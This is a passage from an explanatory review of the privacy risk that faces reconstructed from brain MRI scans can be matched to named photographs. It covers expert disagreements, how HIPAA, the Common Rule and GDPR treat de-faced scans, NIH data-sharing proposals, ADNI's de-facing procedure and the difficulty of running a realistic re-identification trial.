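In a viewpoint first published by the autism research site Spectrum, Pelphrey called the concern "overblown". He cited the agreements and penalties, as well as the technical difficulty of reconstructing and matching faces. The argument from difficulty is weaker now, because four years later a member of Steeg's team with no training in image computing did both with free tools.

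Pelphrey also proposed removing faces from shared scans, which he said would not harm research. That claim is too optimistic, because de-facing changes some brain measurements, though the changes are small for most purposes.

Jwa and colleagues also consider the risk low, mainly because of their simulation. They add that risk depends on harm as well as likelihood, and that a participant identified in a harmless reaction-time experiment would suffer little. They warn against "knee-jerk restrictions" on open data. For sensitive data, they would like a law against misuse, similar to the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. It would punish employers or insurers for exploiting brain data, however it was obtained.

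Schwarz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that removing names and dates "may be insufficient". Steeg and colleagues went further, calling the risk to trial participants significant and asking for mandatory, standardised de-facing. They noted that practice still varies between institutions.

Both sides want faces removed from scans that anyone can download. Jwa's low estimates are for de-faced scans, and the Mayo and Giessen warnings are mostly about scans with faces intact, so both could be right. They still disagree about whether a de-faced scan is safe enough to post openly, and whether anyone should be required to de-face scans. Neither the Giessen experiment, which included only two de-faced scans, nor a simulation that leaves out searches of a single centre can settle the first question.

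### How privacy law treats a face in a scan

Three sets of rules matter most. HIPAA covers US health information, which the holder can make shareable either by removing 18 identifiers (Safe Harbor) or by having a specialist certify that the risk of identification is very small (expert determination). The Common Rule governs federally funded research on people in the United States, and the GDPR applies in the EU. Jwa and colleagues worked out how each would treat a scan with the names and face removed.

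| Rule | Question it poses | Answer for a de-faced scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA, Safe Harbor | Are the 18 identifiers gone, and does the holder lack actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone? | Yes, so the holder may share it |
| HIPAA, expert determination | Is the risk of identification very small? | Most likely yes |
| Common Rule | Can the investigator readily ascertain who the person is? | No, so it is not identifiable |
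| GDPR | Could someone identify the person by reasonably likely means? | Yes, so it remains personal data |

The answers are less clear for a scan that still has its face. HIPAA's list of identifiers includes images "comparable" to full-face photographs, but the rule doesn't say whether a head scan counts. As a precaution, neuroimaging researchers have usually removed the face before sharing scans openly. If a scan is comparable, Safe Harbor requires removing the face, however unlikely a match is.

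If a reconstructed face isn't comparable to a full-face photograph, the "actual knowledge" condition becomes important. The government office that enforces HIPAA says that knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so a hospital could read about the 98 percent match rate and still share intact scans under Safe Harbor.

An expert would probably be stricter. Experts often consider whether the data are distinctive, whether named data exist to compare them with, and whether there is a way to link the two. Faces are distinctive and named photographs are plentiful. Jwa and colleagues consider de-faced scans acceptable because there is no way to link them to named photographs, but the Mayo tests showed that intact scans can be linked, at least in a small gallery.

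The Common Rule leaves "readily ascertain" undefined, and each institution's ethics board interprets it. Under official guidance, the only test is whether the investigator could obtain the key to the participants' code numbers. Read literally, this means a scan with a recognisable face could count as non-identifiable as long as nobody can get the key. Since a 2018 revision, federal agencies have had to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, so this reading may change.

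The GDPR is much stricter. It takes into account the cost, time and technology needed for identification, and Jwa and colleagues conclude that a coded, de-faced scan is "pseudonymised" at best. Anyone who shares or uses it must still comply with the GDPR. Better face recognition hardly changes this, because the scan was already personal data.

Demographic data is another reason for that high bar. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites a study which concluded that 15 demographic attributes are enough to identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. A record with that much detail could identify someone even if the scan showed no face. Jwa and colleagues reply that researchers have shared demographic data for decades with few known incidents, but this is again an argument from silence.

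### What funders and data holders have decided

NIH's data-sharing policy, in force since January 2023, encourages controlled access but doesn't require it. Its guidance allows open sharing if participants have explicitly agreed, or if their institution finds the risk of re-identification in de-identified data very low.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a stricter policy. The draft lists "imaging data of the human face or head regions" among the data that researchers may share only through controlled access. Repositories would have to review each request beforehand, verify the requester's identity, meet security standards and restrict sharing with "countries of concern", which include China and Russia. A repository that only registers its users would not qualify.

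The draft still allows open sharing when participants have explicitly consented to it and their institution finds the risk very low. Scans shared before the policy takes effect could stay where they are. NIH cites both national security and privacy as reasons, so the proposal isn't necessarily a judgment about face recognition alone.

Neuroimaging researchers objected strongly. Jwa, who works with OpenNeuro, called the proposal "a little bit disproportionate" for brain data. The consortium behind a large US project, the Adolescent Brain and Cognitive Development Study, complained that the proposal ignores whether the data are identifiable. The consortium estimated that upgrading repositories could cost an institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and proposed matching the controls to the risk. NIH published its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* in April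 2026 and does not seem to have issued a final policy since.

Participants might not settle the matter either. Katsanis and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 US adults to choose among "open", "gated" and "closed" science for governing data from a health study that included facial images. No option had majority support. The question wasn't about head scans, and many people may not realise that these scans contain a face.

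The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has already chosen a de-facing method. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* (Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a committee reviewed 11 published methods and tested four on 183 scans of 61 participants. All four had acceptably small effects on brain measurements. The committee recommended mri_reface mainly because it did not alter the brain in any of the images. A second test, on 100 other participants, found average differences below 0.05 percent in one measure of brain shrinkage.

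In the study's current phase, hospitals upload their scans to a central archive, and a team at the Mayo Clinic de-faces the types of scan that need it before release. Trained analysts check that the whole face has been removed and the brain is untouched, and they rework any scan that fails. This procedure doesn't affect intact scans from earlier phases that researchers have already downloaded.

Other projects have adopted the principle with weaker tools. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues, 2025) sets out procedures for Bridge2AI, an NIH programme that prepares medical data for AI research. Under these procedures, projects must de-identify scans before wider use, for instance by de-facing them. The paper lists mri_deface and pydeface as common tools for this, although both left some volunteers recognisable in the Mayo tests.

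### Why a realistic trial is hard to arrange

A public repository's data use agreement forbids the obvious experiment of taking its scans and searching the web for the people scanned. Researchers also couldn't check their matches, because only the hospital or study that made the scans has the names.

Researchers would need new volunteers willing to have a picture made from their medical scan sent to a private company. FaceCheck.ID says that it deletes uploaded pictures within 24 hours and doesn't train its software on them, which is partly why Steeg and colleagues chose it, but participants would have to trust the company on this. People with dementia may be unable to give informed consent. The volunteers who agree may be those with little to hide and many pictures online, which would raise the success rate.

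Another difficulty is that a trial would compare patients' scans with the faces of strangers who had not agreed to it. The Giessen searches returned about 71 results per scan. At that rate, a trial with 100 volunteers would return about 7,100 pictures, nearly all of other people.

Steeg and colleagues said that their experiment needed no ethics approval because it wasn't medical research. Data protection rules limited the experiment to their own team, and they expect those rules to hinder larger studies too. An ethics board would presumably want to review any trial that enrolled patients. The results would also become outdated quickly and be hard to reproduce, because the search engine's software and image collection change regularly.

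A trial on the researchers' own computers would avoid some of these problems, since no scan would leave the building. They could add volunteers' old and informal photographs to a large existing research collection, then search it with scans from those volunteers and from others whose photographs they had left out. This would let them count both correct and false matches. They would still have to find out how many volunteers a real search engine has indexed, which they could do with ordinary photographs, as the Giessen team did.
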